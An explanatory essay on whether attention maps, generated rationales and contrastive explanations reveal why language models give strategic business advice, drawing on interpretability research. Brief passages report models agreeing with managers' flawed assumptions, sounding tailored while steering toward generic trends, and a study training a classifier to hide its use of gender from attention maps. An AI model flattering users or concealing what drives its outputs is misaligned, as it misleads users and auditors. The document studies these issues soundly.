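# Attention maps, generated rationales and contrastive explanations of AI strategic advice: what they reveal and what they do not

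## What is being explained when a language model recommends a strategy?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Firms increasingly ask these systems managerial questions, including questions of strategy. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, list the usual uses as pulling together complex information, generating strategic alternatives and explaining trade-offs in ordinary language. The advice usually comes with an explanation. An explanation can show the reader what produced the advice, and it can help the reader decide whether to take it, but doing one of these well is no evidence that it does the other well.

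In an invented case, the managing director of a kitchen-scale manufacturer tells a language model that the firm has a plant with low unit costs, six designers, and two rivals that have recently cut their prices. The director asks whether the firm should compete on price or on distinctive products. The model recommends distinctive products, and its stated reason is that rivals would find the designers' skills hard to copy. The director wants to know whether the information about the designers affected the recommendation.

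### How a prompt becomes advice

The software splits the director's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a series of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens, and another step transforms each list separately.

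From the list at the final position, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A page of advice takes several hundred repetitions. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

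Suppose the reply to the manufacturer opens with "You should compete on", and the model gives "distinctive" a probability of 0.85 as the next token and "price" a probability of 0.10. (The figures are invented and simplified, since a recommendation can become likely well before the model writes the word.) After the model writes "distinctive", the word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The model produces the sentence about the designers in the same way, as a likely continuation of a text that has already recommended distinctive products to a firm with designers.

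The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each continuation of a given prompt is. Developers first train the model to give high probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate well. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) attributes both the good and the bad performance of language models to the fact that they detect and generate patterns in text and are sensitive to how often a pattern occurs in the training data. If business writing praises distinctive products more often than low prices, that could bias the reply toward distinctive products even before the director describes the firm.

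In principle, the question "why did the model recommend this?" can be answered by describing the computation that produced the recommendation, including the prompt, the parameters and any random sampling. That description would not take the form of reasons. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. But their argument doesn't fully establish this. When the model writes later tokens, the attention step draws on the internal numbers at earlier positions as well as on the words there, so some record of what drove the choice could reach the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

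### Why strategic advice is hard to check

A model's advice on whether to compete through low prices or distinctive products is harder to check than its code, which the director can have someone run, or its forecast of next month's sales, which the director can check in a month. The strategic options are few and so broad that the circumstances of almost any firm will support either. Results take years and also depend on exchange rates, rivals' moves and how well the firm carried out the plan, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

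Ozturk Birim and colleagues distinguish this kind of ambiguity, where it is unclear how to frame the problem, from risk, where a manager can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes. They note that older decision-support software handled structured data such as inventory levels well but was fragile in strategic settings, where the variables are often vague and the causal links unclear.

The difficulty shows in how researchers grade such advice. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave 30 managerial scenarios, some strategic and some closer to daily operations, to four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They found that the advice improved once people had cleared up the ambiguities in the question. They measured improvement with an automated judge, validated by humans, which scored agreement, actionability, the quality of the reasons given and respect for the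 constraints in the question. None of these scores measures whether a firm that followed the advice did well, and it is hard to see how one could have.

A director with no right answer to compare the advice against is in much the same position and also judges it by the reasons given, so fluent reasons can mislead. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that models often answer ambiguous questions confidently when they should signal uncertainty. In their tests, some models also went along with a manager's flawed assumptions, while others challenged them.

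### Three kinds of explanation

An attention map shows how much one position in the text drew on the others during the attention step, usually by shading the words of the prompt. On a map of the manufacturer's prompt, "six designers" might appear dark and "low unit costs" pale. Attention maps are appealing because the shading comes from the model's computation rather than from what the model writes about itself. But a model performs the attention step many times, in every layer, and someone has to choose which results to display.

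A rationale is text the model generates that states reasons for its answer, like the sentence about the designers. This is the kind of explanation ordinary users see. They can read it without technical training, and generating it doesn't require access to the model's internals. A rationale can include things that a map of the prompt could not show, such as a general claim about how rivals behave, but like any text, it can be false.

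A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the model recommended distinctive products rather than low prices. It compares the option the model chose (the fact) with an alternative (the foil) and leaves out whatever supports both equally. For example, good relations with retailers would help the manufacturer under either strategy, so they don't explain the choice between them. Some contrastive explanations are prose that the model writes, and others come from calculations on the model itself.

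### Which rationales users get to see

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, in which they try approaches and abandon those that fail. The model draws on this trace when it writes the answer, so a different trace could have led to different advice. A summary is a shorter rewrite of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a rationale the model writes after its answer, either in the next sentence or in reply to a later question. The manufacturer's sentence about designers is post-hoc because it came after the recommendation. If the model had gone through the firm's strengths before recommending a strategy, the same sentence would have been part of a reasoning trace.

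The leading companies do not release the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers building on Claude, no setting returns the raw text, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. Recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default, and prompts that try to get the model to include its internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw tokens and gives summaries only to developers who opt in. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the raw text.

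Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain an exception. A contributor to the developers' forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* says OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, gives full access to its reasoning.

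A director who uses a commercial product therefore reads post-hoc reasons, perhaps with a summary of the model's reasoning trace. The trace may not reflect what drove the answer, and the summarising model may introduce further errors. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers have no trace to check them against.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and benefit to the decision

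Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly states what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues draw this distinction and add actionability, by which they mean the power of an explanation to help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. The simplest related measure is benefit to the decision, which is whether people who see the explanation decide better than people who see only the advice.

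An explanation can have any of these properties and lack the other two. The manufacturer's case, with some further invention, supplies examples.

Suppose an engineer works out exactly which internal quantities produced the recommendation and gives the director a table of several thousand values. The table is a faithful explanation, but the director cannot understand it, and so cannot judge whether it is convincing, and it does not affect the decision.

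Or suppose the sentence about the designers is plausible enough to persuade the whole board, but the model would have recommended distinctive products even if the prompt had not mentioned designers. The firm's real advantage was its cheap plant, which it now neglects.

In a stranger case, the model garbles its reasons and writes that the designers keep unit costs low. The director does not believe this, and the designers had no influence on the recommendation. But the director checks the claim with the accounts department, learns that three of the six designers are leaving in the spring, and makes a better decision as a result.

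Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor may recognise it as flawed. Similarly, the manufacturer's head of production might notice a flaw in the sentence about designers that an outside board member would miss.

Neither sort of reader can judge an explanation's faithfulness by rereading it. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by deleting the designers from the prompt, and see whether the advice changes as the explanation implies it should. The obstacles Herrewijnen and colleagues describe include that identical prompts can produce different outputs and that removing a comma can change the answer, so a single changed answer proves little.

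They also hold that benefit depends on faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right for some purposes. A director who wants to know whether the advice would survive the designers' departure, for example, needs a true account of the model. But they also propose treating explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. The model would set out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records, so it hardly matters how the model reached its output. Faithfulness and benefit therefore need separate tests, since an unfaithful explanation may still be useful in this way.

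### A leaning that no single answer shows

There is evidence that something other than the facts of the case influences models' strategic advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, choose between pairs of opposed strategies. They reported the results that March in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts the number of simulations at 15,000, while IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* says the researchers asked tens of thousands of times.

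The pairs represented seven standard tensions in management, which University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* sets out:

- exploring new possibilities or exploiting existing capabilities
- centralisation or decentralisation
- the short term or the long term
- competition or collaboration
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation or commodification
- automating work or augmenting the people who do it

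Textbooks call the kitchen-scale manufacturer's question differentiation versus commodification. The study varied both the company in the prompt, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording, from an open question to an instruction to go through the pros and cons. If the models were basing their choices on the circumstances, those choices should have changed as the circumstances did.

They did not across most of the tensions. Almost all the models advised differentiation over competing on low cost, nearly always preferred augmentation to automation, and favoured the long term even when short-term measures might decide whether the firm survived. The models differed notably from one another only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring and others leaned towards exploiting what the firm already had. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models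 often recommended both options at once, which strategy scholars regard as risky because it blurs a firm's priorities. Romasanta and colleagues named the pattern "trendslop" and found that better prompts and richer context had limited effect.

The study shows that the description of the company did little to change the choice of strategy, which is a problem for advice presented as fitted to the company. Cost leadership is a well-established strategy that Michael Porter's classic work on competition treats as a serious option. The study does not show that any particular recommendation was wrong, because there were no correct answers to compare it with, and differentiation may well have suited many of the companies in the prompts.

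The researchers' explanation is less secure. They point to the training text, where words like "augmentation" have favourable associations and "commodification" unfavourable ones. That fits McBride's picture of machines sensitive to frequency. But later training on people's ratings might reward the same words, and an experiment that varies prompts and counts choices cannot separate the two influences. Rogelberg goes further and writes that the AI is not analysing the situation at all. A model that used the details but started with a preference strong enough to outweigh them would produce much the same counts, and the modest effect of added context fits that reading better.

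A later experiment found similar convergence outside business. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. Computer science made up 90% of the answers on what to study, and 98% of the answers that named anywhere to put $10,000 named an index fund. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models all gave the same second one. Specific details about the asker did change the answers, which seems more encouraging than the strategy study. But Collier's questions were general, and details may matter more there than in a forced choice between two options with strong associations.

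Suppose a second invented manufacturer, with no designers but many loyal customers, asks the same model the same question. The model again recommends distinctive products, this time because loyal customers will pay more for them. Each reply, read alone, looks made for the firm that asked. Romasanta and colleagues warn of this in a remark that Rogelberg quotes, saying that a model "can sound highly tailored to your situation while quietly steering you" towards a handful of current trends. The researchers could see this leaning because they had thousands of answers to compare, whereas a managing director has only one. Would an attention map, a rationale or a contrastive explanation of that one answer reveal the leaning?

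## How is an attention map made, and what does it record?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer moves information from one position in the text to another only during the attention step, so that step is a natural place to look for which parts of the text the model drew on.

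### Queries, keys and values

An attention head is one unit that carries out the attention step. It multiplies the list of numbers at each position by three learned tables and gets three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what would be useful at this position, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is what that position passes on. The head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For all positions at once, the computation is:

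$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and $QK^{\top}$ is the table of scores. Softmax, the formula that turned vocabulary scores into probabilities in the previous section, turns each row of the table into attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives each position a weighted average of the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, keeps long queries and keys from producing very large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores would leave the model with almost no signal to learn from during training.

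During training, a model that writes from left to right could copy the next token if it could look ahead. The software therefore sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to a widely used software library, shows the resulting table for five tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two positions, and the fifth to all five.

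The order of the prompt therefore matters. The kitchen-scale manufacturer's prompt mentions the designers before the rivals' price cuts and the question, so the model's computation at the word "designers" cannot use either. The model can combine these facts only at later positions.

### Why the darkest word may matter little

Suppose the model is about to produce the word "distinctive", and one head has only three earlier words to attend to. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, their scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

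In a real model, each word's value is a long list of numbers. This example uses a single number to represent how far each word's value pushes the model towards recommending distinctive products.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Push of its value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivals | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| designers | 1.10 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| plant | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A map of these weights would show "rivals" twice as dark as "designers", but "designers" contributes ten times as much.

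For this reason, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the weight and the value together in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once. Full stops, commas and the markers that separate paragraphs received very large weights but generally contributed little, because their values were small. For the separator markers, weight and size of value tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between them.

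For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero, and the sizes typically stayed within about a fifth of the average. The twentyfold gap between "rivals" and "designers" is therefore extreme as a difference in size. But a value's size doesn't determine how strongly it pushes the choice between price and distinctiveness, because a large value can carry information irrelevant to that choice, such as the fact that a noun is plural.

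The shading also doesn't show which way a word pushed the model. If the value of "designers" pushed the model towards low prices by 2.0, the weight would still be 0.3 and the map would look the same. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) makes this point in a mathematical study of a one-layer model, and adds that later steps can cancel a word's effect altogether, whatever its weight.

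Because the weights in each row add up to 1, some word is always dark, even if none of the words made a difference. The map can shade only words in the text. The preference for differentiation that Romasanta and colleagues found across models is presumably stored in the parameters, so the map can't show it. A map for the second manufacturer could shade "loyal customers" heavily even though the model would have recommended distinctive products to almost anyone.

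### From thousands of heads to one picture

Each layer has several heads, each with its own learned tables. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and stacks of six layers. Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* page describes an open-weight model that Tencent released in 2026, which by default has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. If the manufacturer's prompt has 100 tokens, the position that produces "distinctive" has 512,000 attention weights, and every other token of the reply has its own set. To give each prompt token a single shade, someone has to choose a position in the reply and then discard or combine nearly all of its weights.

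One option is to show a single head. Heads do specialise. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, reports that some heads in BERT attend to the direct objects of verbs and others to the determiners of nouns. But with 5,120 heads, there will very likely be one that shades "designers" and another that shades "low unit costs". A map of one head therefore needs a better reason for choosing that head than that the map looks sensible.

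A map can also combine the heads. Suppose four heads give "designers" weights of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, and give "costs" weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. "Costs" has the higher average weight (0.3 against 0.2), but "designers" has the higher maximum (0.8 against 0.4). Maps commonly show either the average or the maximum, and Lopardo and colleagues note that the two can lead to very different explanations.

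Anyone making an attention map must also choose which layers to include. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tried combining 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers of left-to-right models and found that the best number depended on the dataset and on the measure of success. Too few layers could miss useful evidence, and too many could add noise. The paper tested a more elaborate method than a plain attention map, but the same choice arises for a plain map, and there is no obvious way to make it.

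### What a word's position holds in later layers

An attention map labels each position with a word, but that word fully describes what is at the position only in the first layer. There, the list of numbers at "designers" comes from that word and its place in the text. After one attention step, the list also contains information from earlier words, and after 40 layers it may contain a lot about the low-cost plant. If "designers" is dark in a late layer, the head drew on this mixture, but the map doesn't show which part of it mattered.

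Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, observed the effect in a six-layer model they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", a good map should pick out "key". The attention weights differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers, and above the third they were almost uniform. Abnar and Zuidema suggest this is because the positions may all carry similar information by then.

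Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original words. A transformer adds the result of each attention step to the list already at a position, so part of the old content stays where it was. Rollout represents this by mixing the weights, averaged over heads, half and half with a table $I$ in which every position attends only to itself. It then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

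$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I \qquad\qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The multiplication follows every path by which a word's information could have reached a position and adds up the shares. In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the result agreed with the effects of blanking out words much better than the last layer's weights did.

Rollout ignores the values, so a heavily weighted word counts in full even if its value adds nothing to the output. It also ignores the feed-forward step in each layer and assumes an even split between attention and the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's internal states evolve.

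Left-to-right models pose a worse problem. Abnar and Zuidema's experiment used a model that could attend in both directions, and they warned that rollout would favour the start of the text if later positions were masked. A two-token example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose that in every layer the second token gives the first a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while the first can attend only to itself. After the half-and-half mixing, the second token keeps 0.7 of its content in each layer and takes 0.3 from the first. After ten layers it has kept $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, so rollout attributes about 97% of the second token's content to the first token, even though the attention weight in each layer is only 60%.

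Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. But the distortion doesn't always appear where this argument implies. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to generative models, large artefacts appeared at the last two patches of an image, possibly because of the mask. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adds that combining all layers this way can produce maps too noisy or diffuse to identify the important words.

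Rollout also does not depend on which answer the model favours, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. In the manufacturer's case, the model computes the probabilities of "distinctive" and "price" at the same position and therefore from the same attention weights. Any way of combining those weights gives the same map for both options.

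### Attention sinks

In many current models, the darkest spot on an unedited attention map is the first token. This is normally a marker with no meaning of its own that the software places before every text. Researchers call such a spot an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the models studied gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta.

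The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to exactly one, so the head must put that weight somewhere even when no word is relevant (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to the first token and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, no other token ever changes it through attention.

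A head that puts most of its attention on a token with a small value adds almost nothing to the computation. Barbero and colleagues examined such a head in Google's Gemma 7B. It concentrates on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value of all the tokens they plotted. Most of the time, then, the head contributes very little, even though the map shows intense attention to the marker.

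Barbero and colleagues argue that idling is useful because it stops deep models from blending all positions. When they changed one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the start marker than with it.

Some researchers think sinks do more than this. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that read both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the output. A start marker at the first position can't hold information about the manufacturer, because the mask prevents anything later in the prompt from reaching it. The claim could be true of sinks further along, such as those that form on uninformative patches of an image.

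The designer of an attention map has to decide what to do with the sink. If it stays in, the prompt looks nearly blank. If the marker holds 80% of the attention and the designer removes it and rescales the rest, every remaining weight grows fivefold, so a word with a weight of 0.02 appears as 0.10. This makes a head that was almost idle look as if it were concentrating on the prompt.

Newer designs reduce the sink. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero, and attention to the first token fell to 4.8%. According to Rizwan and colleagues, production models now use this mechanism. They did not reproduce the effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters and are probably too small to be good evidence about commercial ones. A map of the attention weights still omits the gate, so it can show a head spreading its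 weights over the prompt without showing that the gate blocks most of the result.

### Who can obtain the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can extract its attention weights. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting that returns one array per layer, with a weight for every head and every pair of positions. The basic attention routine builds these arrays in full. The faster routines that most people use produce the same output without storing the arrays, so a researcher who wants a map generally has to switch to the slower basic routine. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a model with 5,120 heads would produce about 500 billion weights, or roughly a terabyte of data, but researchers can keep just the rows they need.

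Some new models have no ordinary attention weights in most of their layers. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, use linear attention. These layers update a fixed-size summary with each token instead of computing a softmax over all the earlier positions. A conventional attention map could therefore cover only the other 24 layers.

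The managing director, who uses a commercial service, generally can't get attention weights. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for developers, lists the extra data they can request, including search results, an encrypted form of the reasoning and the log-probabilities of output tokens, but not attention weights. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini lists response fields for log-probabilities, safety ratings, citations and the sources used. A sample response from Anthropic contains the text, the model's name, the reason it stopped and a token count. Where a provider offers log-probabilities, the director could use them to see how close "price" came to being the next word, but not why the model produced a different one.

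Releasing the attention weights for the prompt alone would not help much with models that reason before they answer. Such a model can use the facts about the firm both directly and through its reasoning trace, so a map would also need to include the words of the trace, which the leading companies withhold.

The director could instead paste the prompt and the reply into an open-weight model and map its attention. The map would accurately record the substitute's attention weights, but it would not explain the commercial model, even if both models recommended distinctive products. Nearly all models favor distinctive products, so agreement on this is poor evidence that two models work alike. Models can also produce the same output with very different attention. Lopardo and colleagues cite a study in which a transformer could solve a simple counting task in two ways, one with attention that varied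 with the words and one with attention that largely ignored them.

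## Does an attention map identify the words that drove the advice?

Sometimes it does, but the map doesn't show when. Since 2019 researchers have tested attention maps by changing the input words or the attention weights and measuring how the output changes. The results vary with the model, the task and even the method of removing a word. The most convincing findings about attention come from experiments that alter what a particular attention head does, which a managing director using a commercial chatbot cannot run.

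### The dispute of 2019

By 2019, many papers presented attention maps on the assumption that heavily weighted words were responsible for a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that assumption, mainly on models that classify text. One model predicted whether a film review was positive, and another whether a hospital discharge summary indicated diabetes. Most of the models processed the text with a recurrent network that passed information from word to word in both directions, then applied a single attention step.

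They compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the output changes. The gradient is how steeply the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

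On film reviews, tau between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37, so the two rankings ordered about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Tau between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both figures were around 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed more closely with each other than with attention.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the rank correlation (tau) between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to arise because the recurrent network mixes information across words before the attention step. Similar mixing makes the late layers of a transformer hard to map to individual words.

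In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and substituted different attention weights. In one negative review, the model's weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's estimate that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the estimate by only 0.006. For a large share of the texts, they found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights did change the output there, probably because a few words are enough to indicate diabetes.

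These substitutions undermine the claim that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste". They don't show that "waste" was unimportant, since the recurrent network may already have copied information about it to the position of "was". Jain and Wallace also warned that gradient and leave-one-out measures are not ground truth, so a low correlation with them is only indirect evidence against attention as an explanation.

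Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights at least rank the inputs to the attention step correctly. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and reran the final classification. This usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item did. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's decision.

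Repeated evidence in the text could produce this result. If the manufacturer's prompt mentioned the designers twice, deleting either mention might not change the advice, even though deleting both would. So Serrano and Smith also erased items one after another, starting with the one with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. They then repeated the test with the items ordered by gradient instead.

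In every model that mixed words before the attention step, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures to change the decision outnumbered those where the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Some decisions stayed the same even after most of the text's highly weighted words were removed. In models without the mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. It often beat a random order, so it carries some information, but a reader who looks only at the darkest words can miss what the decision depended on.

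### The reply and the narrower claim

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substituted weights. A model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, and would never have produced the substitutes. Jain and Wallace had also searched for substitutes separately for each text. For an average film review, which has 179 tokens, the search could adjust 179 weights to keep one output number unchanged, so its success was unsurprising.

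In the first of their four proposed tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter forced all the attention weights to be equal. Performance hardly fell on two sets of news texts, so they dropped both datasets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of them was the set of baseball and hockey posts, where Jain and Wallace had found some of their weakest correlations.

For the second test, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights hardly varied on short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

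The third test was a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a second model to reproduce the first model's outputs on all the texts, while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first model's. On film reviews, the second model was just as accurate and its weights were clearly different, although the difference was smaller than the one Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text.

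The remaining test asked whether the weights are any use outside the model that produced them. A simpler model, which sees each word in isolation, had to combine the words using weights from one of several sources. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
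| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights beat equal weights on all four tasks and beat the rival's weights on three, so they evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not identify the words behind a particular output, because a word can be a good clue to diabetes in general without having decided one patient's case.

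Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that attention can provide an explanation, not the only correct one. They said that whether this is good enough depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or a faithful one. They also confirmed that a model with quite different weights can sometimes give the same answers, and they advised caution in looking for one true account in an attention map. The two papers were therefore closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest.

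Lopardo and colleagues recount that later researchers thought the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when other input attribution methods already exist.

The 2019 experiments used small models with one or two attention steps, and most of the tasks had ten possible answers or fewer. The manufacturer's advice is hundreds of words long and comes from a model with thousands of attention heads. Serrano and Smith doubted that their erasure test would carry over to text generation, where almost any change to the input might alter the next word.

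### Pale words that matter and dark words that count against the answer

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a model to use a word while giving it almost no attention. They trained classifiers to read a short biography and decide whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, using data selected so that gender was a useful clue. With ordinary training, about half of one model's attention went to words such as "she" and "Mr". After training that penalised attention to those words, the share fell below 0.1% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that could not see the words reached only 93.3%, so the retrained model must still have been using them. Information about gender had spread to neighbouring positions before the attention step.

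Three graduate students then looked at maps for 50 predictions from each model and judged whether gender had influenced each one. They answered yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and for none of the retrained model's. A supplier therefore could not prove that a hiring tool ignores gender by showing that gendered words are pale on its attention map. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything in this way.

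Dark words can mislead too, since the shading doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the darkest item counts against it. They took the item with the largest weight, removed it in three different ways, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

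$$\Delta C = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full input}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input without the item})$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, the model became more confident when the item was removed, so the item had counted against the answer. This happened in 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. In one Yelp review that the model judged negative, the map marked both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as important, without showing that they had opposite effects on the judgment.

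The test counts any rise in confidence, however small, so some of these items may hardly have mattered. Liu and colleagues removed most of the errors by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative. The rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. They also found that standard tests of faithfulness missed the problem because those tests remove many words at once, which hides the reversed effect of a single top word. In small models, the error rate rose as they added layers.

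### Tests on large language models

Attribution is hard to grade because nobody knows which words drove a large model's answer to an ordinary question. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, avoids this problem by using an established test called a needle in a haystack. The tester hides one relevant fact in a long irrelevant text and asks about it, so a good attribution method should give nearly all the importance to that fact.

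All seven popular methods they tried gave substantial importance to irrelevant text, and the error grew as the input got longer. Their own method, which adjusts the attention to each token and calculates the effect on the output, was 10% to 30% more accurate and remained effective on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. A director who pastes in an annual report would be using the seven methods where they are weakest. A strategy question is also harder than finding a single relevant fact, since dozens of facts in the report could reasonably bear on the choice.

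Another approach is to compare the highlighted words with words picked at random. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using both attention and gradients. They kept the 20% of words that a method ranked highest, got rid of the rest, and measured how much of the model's confidence survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

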